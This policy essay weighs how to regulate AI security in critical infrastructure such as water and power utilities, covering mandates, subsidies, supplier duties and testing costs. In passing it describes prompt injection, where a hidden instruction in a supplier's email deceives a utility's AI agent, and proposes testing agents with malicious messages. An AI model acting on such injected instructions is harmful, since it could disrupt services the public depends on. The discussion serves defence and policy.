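Most AI in critical infrastructure probably doesn't need separate security laws, but the existing rules need additions to cover weaknesses such as prompt injection. It is harder to say whether those rules should be compulsory, because the evidence on compulsory regimes is limited and much of the argument is about who should pay.

### Adding AI to the existing rules

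CISA and its partners treat AI as part of the security work that operators already do, for example by telling them to include it in their incident response plans. The main argument for this approach is that the most useful safeguards apply to any software. If a water utility's work-order system requires a planner's login, that rule stops both a deceived AI agent and an intruder who has taken over the agent's account.

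Many practitioners seem to agree. The Internet Security Alliance, a trade group, asked security chiefs in defence, energy, health, finance and information technology what was going wrong with AI. Its president, Larry Clinton, said they found most of the risk around the model, in its permissions, tools, data connections and monitoring, and that most of the controls they needed were extensions of ones they already had.

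But the same security chiefs also supplied good arguments for treating AI differently. They said that rules written for software or for human users don't fully fit agents, which carry out actions themselves. They also said that annual assessments can't keep up with systems that retrain and gain new tools between reviews. If the utility tests its agent every January and the vendor replaces the model in February, the utility will spend eleven months running a model that nobody has tested while holding a valid certificate. (These are the opinions of people at organisations that already use AI heavily, and the alliance used AI tools to find where the five sectors agreed.)

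Supporters of separate duties point to failures that ordinary controls miss. A hidden instruction can arrive in a genuine supplier's email, through a channel the operator left open on purpose, and a model can drift without any intruder. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* adds that people can't always predict how machine learning will behave, so an engineer can't check it line by line like a conventional program.

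AI also creates dependencies between sectors that have different regulators. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, point out that AI needs power, water and telecommunications, while the companies that supply these increasingly need AI. A blackout could shut down the data centre running the model that a grid company uses to restore power. An electricity regulator that inspects only the grid company might miss this dependency.

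Regulators could close these gaps without separate rules for AI. NERC could state that retraining a model counts as a configuration change, and a water inspector could ask for the results of prompt-injection tests. Separate rules would also need a legal definition of the AI they cover, and such definitions leave some systems out. The EU's high-risk category and Montana's law probably wouldn't cover the utility's maintenance model or its agent. Rules based on the harm a device could do, like those for the American grid, avoid this problem.

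General rules have the opposite weakness, because an operator can comply with them without thinking about AI. The additions therefore have to be specific. A rule to "test the agent again whenever the vendor changes the model" gives an inspector something to check, whereas "manage the risks of AI" would change very little. Sledjeski's MITRE paper, *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, offers Congress a way to prioritize AI security measures if it decides to regulate.

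### The case for basics first

Industrial security groups are more worried about ordinary weaknesses. In a November 2026 report, the OT Cyber Coalition makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, covering stronger basic cybersecurity, AI-based defences for OT, and resilience during disruptions. According to The IT Nerd, the coalition also wants stronger secure-by-design requirements, protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, and more money for operators that can't afford security.

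The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure wants chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test their response and recovery, Geller (2026) reports in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy were among the companies that launched the alliance in February 2026. Geller describes it as a response to some operators' loss of faith in federal help.

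Lee, the head of Dragos, wants operators to test AI as rigorously as they have always tested control systems, but he doesn't ask for special AI rules. His first priority is better monitoring of operational technology (OT). He also expects an AI market correction at some point and advises operators to ask now what would happen if a supplier's product disappeared overnight.

Lee's main figure comes from his company's own report. Industrial organisations with comprehensive OT monitoring took an average of five days to detect and contain ransomware, compared with 42 days across the industry. Monitoring very likely explains some of that gap, but organisations that pay for it probably also have more security staff and better backups. Ransomware is also easier to notice than a slowly drifting model.

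All of these groups have commercial interests. Dragos sells monitoring. Companies that sell industrial security products, including Claroty and Nozomi Networks, founded the OT Cyber Coalition, whose members could gain from public spending on AI-based defences. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) lists the chief executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among its members, and one of its aims is to promote the secure adoption of language models. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but they matter to an operator because nobody in these groups makes money when a utility decides it doesn't need AI.

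The strength of the "basics first" argument depends on the operator. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) describes an attack on Braham, a Minnesota city of fewer than 2,000 people. Hackers shut down the controls of its water treatment plant and well, and officials asked residents to save water until staff restored the system hours later. The argument clearly holds for a city like Braham, but a national grid company that secured its controllers years ago can't use it to postpone testing its demand-forecasting model.

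### Voluntary or compulsory?

The economic case for government action is that operators bear only part of the cost of their failures. Suppose a safeguard costs a utility $50,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a major outage from 2% to 1%. An outage would cost the utility $1 million and its customers $20 million. The safeguard saves the utility an average of only $10,000 a year, so the utility has no financial reason to buy it. But it saves the utility and its customers together an average of $210,000 a year, which makes it worthwhile overall.

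Clinton accepts this reasoning and says market forces alone won't produce enough security. But he prefers incentives, legal certainty and shared services to detailed mandates, and all five groups of security chiefs prefer incentives too. He also warns that five separate sets of sector rules for one shared problem would multiply the cost without adding security. The calculation can't show whether a subsidy or a mandate is better. Either would get the safeguard installed, but taxpayers would pay for a subsidy and the utility's customers would pay for a mandate.

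Evidence from existing mandatory regimes is mixed.

Security spending seems to be rising. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported in *NIS Investments 2024* that security made up 9% of IT investment at the organisations it surveyed, 1.9 percentage points more than in 2022. The approaching NIS2 rules may have contributed, but attacks were also increasing, and ENISA had no comparison group of similar organisations outside the rules. Of those surveyed, 89% expected to need more security staff to comply with NIS2.

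A mandate doesn't guarantee compliance. In 2019 a large American power company agreed to a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of the grid security standards, which had been compulsory for about a decade. Federal agencies had a much simpler task, which was to list their networked OT and similar devices by a White House deadline of September 2024. A government watchdog later found that only 7 of the 22 civilian agencies it reviewed had fully done so, Greig reports.

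The OT Cyber Coalition uses that result to argue that guidance isn't enough and that CISA should issue a binding directive for federal OT. But the inventory was already required, so the result is better evidence that a requirement needs an enforced deadline and a named person responsible for meeting it. The coalition also wants agencies to name such a person. Equipment such as chillers and badge readers often belongs to a facilities team while the network belongs to the IT department, so each can assume the other is handling security.

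The evidence is weakest on whether the rules improve outcomes. There appears to be no public case of a cyberattack causing a blackout in the United States, but that was also true before the grid standards existed. Attackers recently reached hundreds of systems in the lightly regulated water sector, but comparing that sector with the grid can't isolate the effect of the rules, because big power companies have far more money and staff than small water systems. The SANS finding that regulated sites suffered less damage has the same problem.

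American water law offers a fairer test, because its duty to assess risks and plan for emergencies applies only to systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Systems that serve 3,200 and 3,400 people should otherwise be very similar. Researchers could scan the internet for exposed controllers in both groups, which would be much quicker than waiting for attacks. If the larger systems had no fewer exposed controllers, the duty would probably be achieving little, though the test couldn't show whether a stronger duty would work.

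### The water rule that the EPA withdrew

In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check water systems' cybersecurity under their existing duty to inspect the systems' equipment and operation. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two water associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had exceeded its powers and skipped the public consultation that a new rule requires. Opponents also said the checks would raise customers' bills, according to a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*.

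A federal appeals court suspended the instruction in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The court never ruled on whether the agency had the authority, and the checks ended too soon to show whether they would have made water systems safer. New York's financial regulator could safely explain how its rules applied to AI because it already had a detailed cybersecurity regulation, whereas the EPA was trying to read cybersecurity requirements into a rule about inspecting water systems.

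In August 2026, Democratic senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would give the agency clear authority to require utilities to fix weaknesses it identifies and to make large utilities undergo cybersecurity evaluations. The bill's chances look poor. The executive quoted by TechRadar counted nine similar bills in this Congress and the last, none of which had reached a vote.

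The water industry is divided. In *NAWC Statement On Passage Of A Comprehensive Cybersecurity Resolution*, Powelson, speaking for private water companies, calls on Congress to create an independent, sector-led body to write enforceable national standards, much as NERC does for electricity. People who understand water systems would then write the rules, though they might go easy on themselves. Powelson says private companies have already invested heavily in their defences, so national standards would probably cost them less than they would cost a small town.

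### What a small utility can afford

Security testing has large fixed costs, which burden small utilities most, even though their AI agents may be just as easy to deceive as a large utility's. If a proper test of an agent costs $40,000, a city utility with 160,000 customer accounts would pay 25 cents per account, while a town utility with 800 accounts would pay $50.

The Water Cyber Shield Act would provide $300 million a year, or about $6,000 for each of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems. That is less than a sixth of the cost of the test, and the money is also meant to pay for upgrades. Most small systems probably have no AI agent to test, so targeted grants would go further. But the government would first have to find out which utilities use AI and for what. DFRLab's *OT Cyber Policy* (2024), a brief from the Atlantic Council think tank, warned that federal agencies lacked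 the data to decide which OT to protect first. Requiring operators to file a short declaration of the AI they use in OT would be one of the cheapest duties and would make the others easier to design.

An outside organisation could do much of the work for small utilities. The Water Watch Center, set up by the volunteer project DEF CON Franklin and the National Rural Water Association, plans to use services from five security companies to monitor 91% of community water systems. The association was one of the two that joined the case against the EPA, so it apparently objects more to mandates than to help. The centre will look for intruders and probably wouldn't notice a false delivery date in a work order. But a centre like this could also use a standard set of malicious messages to test copies of its members' agents.

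Free tools are less useful to a utility that has no staff to run them. IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter asking governments, AI developers and security vendors to give operators wider access to defensive AI. IANS's advisers replied that the hard part is turning these tools into readiness, which takes trained people and sound basic security. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET, likewise recommends helping poorer operators with staff and expertise as well as money.

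### Should suppliers carry the duty?

A supplier can often fix a problem once for all its customers. Suppose 2,000 utilities buy the same agent and each spends $20,000 testing the model for the same weaknesses, for a total of $40 million. If the supplier did one thorough test for $1 million and passed on the whole cost, each utility would pay $500.

But no supplier can test each utility's own procedures, so suppliers and operators could divide the duties the same way as for red-teaming. Suppliers would test the model, announce changes and report unsafe behaviour. Operators would remain responsible for permissions, approvals and a way to work without the AI. EU law already divides duties roughly this way for high-risk systems.

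Suppliers might respond with higher prices or with contract terms that forbid any use near a plant. Higher prices wouldn't necessarily be bad, because buyers would see more of the product's real cost. Broad exclusions would be worse, since a utility that ignored them would have no one to hold responsible. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure includes both AI suppliers and their customers, so it may struggle to take a strong position on this.

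### The operators' objection

John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations in reports like the OT Cyber Coalition's are good advice but 15 or 20 years late. Many plants rely on equipment they can't easily replace and sometimes can't isolate from the rest of the network without disrupting service. Their engineers keep it safe with complicated workarounds. A rule that simply orders plants to segment the network could therefore cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent.

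This objection is strong against strict deadlines for old equipment but much weaker against duties for AI, because most AI in plants is new and an operator can usually choose not to install it. A law could leave a 20-year-old controller alone and still require a tested fallback before anyone connects a model to it. Pendleton and colleagues want such measures now because they expect later repairs to be difficult and prohibitively expensive. They compare AI with the internet, which has exposed utilities to many cyber threats since they began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s.

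Operators can fairly reply that if compliance costs more than a small utility's maintenance model saves, the utility will go without the model and may miss failing pumps that the model would have detected. Duties should therefore depend on what the AI can do. A model that only ranks repairs might need an inventory entry and a fallback, while one that sets a chlorine dose should also need independent testing.

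### Facts and money

Some of these disagreements are factual, and research could settle them. To find out whether existing rules protect AI, testers could attack AI systems at operators that have passed their normal security audits. If the attacks mostly failed, the case for additional duties would be much weaker.

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible for water, called the recent attacks frightening and told Willson that utilities lack the capacity to deal with them. Supporters of the Water Cyber Shield Act could say the same, but Capito wants more resources, while the bill combines money with orders. No experiment can determine whether a town of 2,000 people should pay for its own protection or whether taxpayers or the customers of AI companies should.
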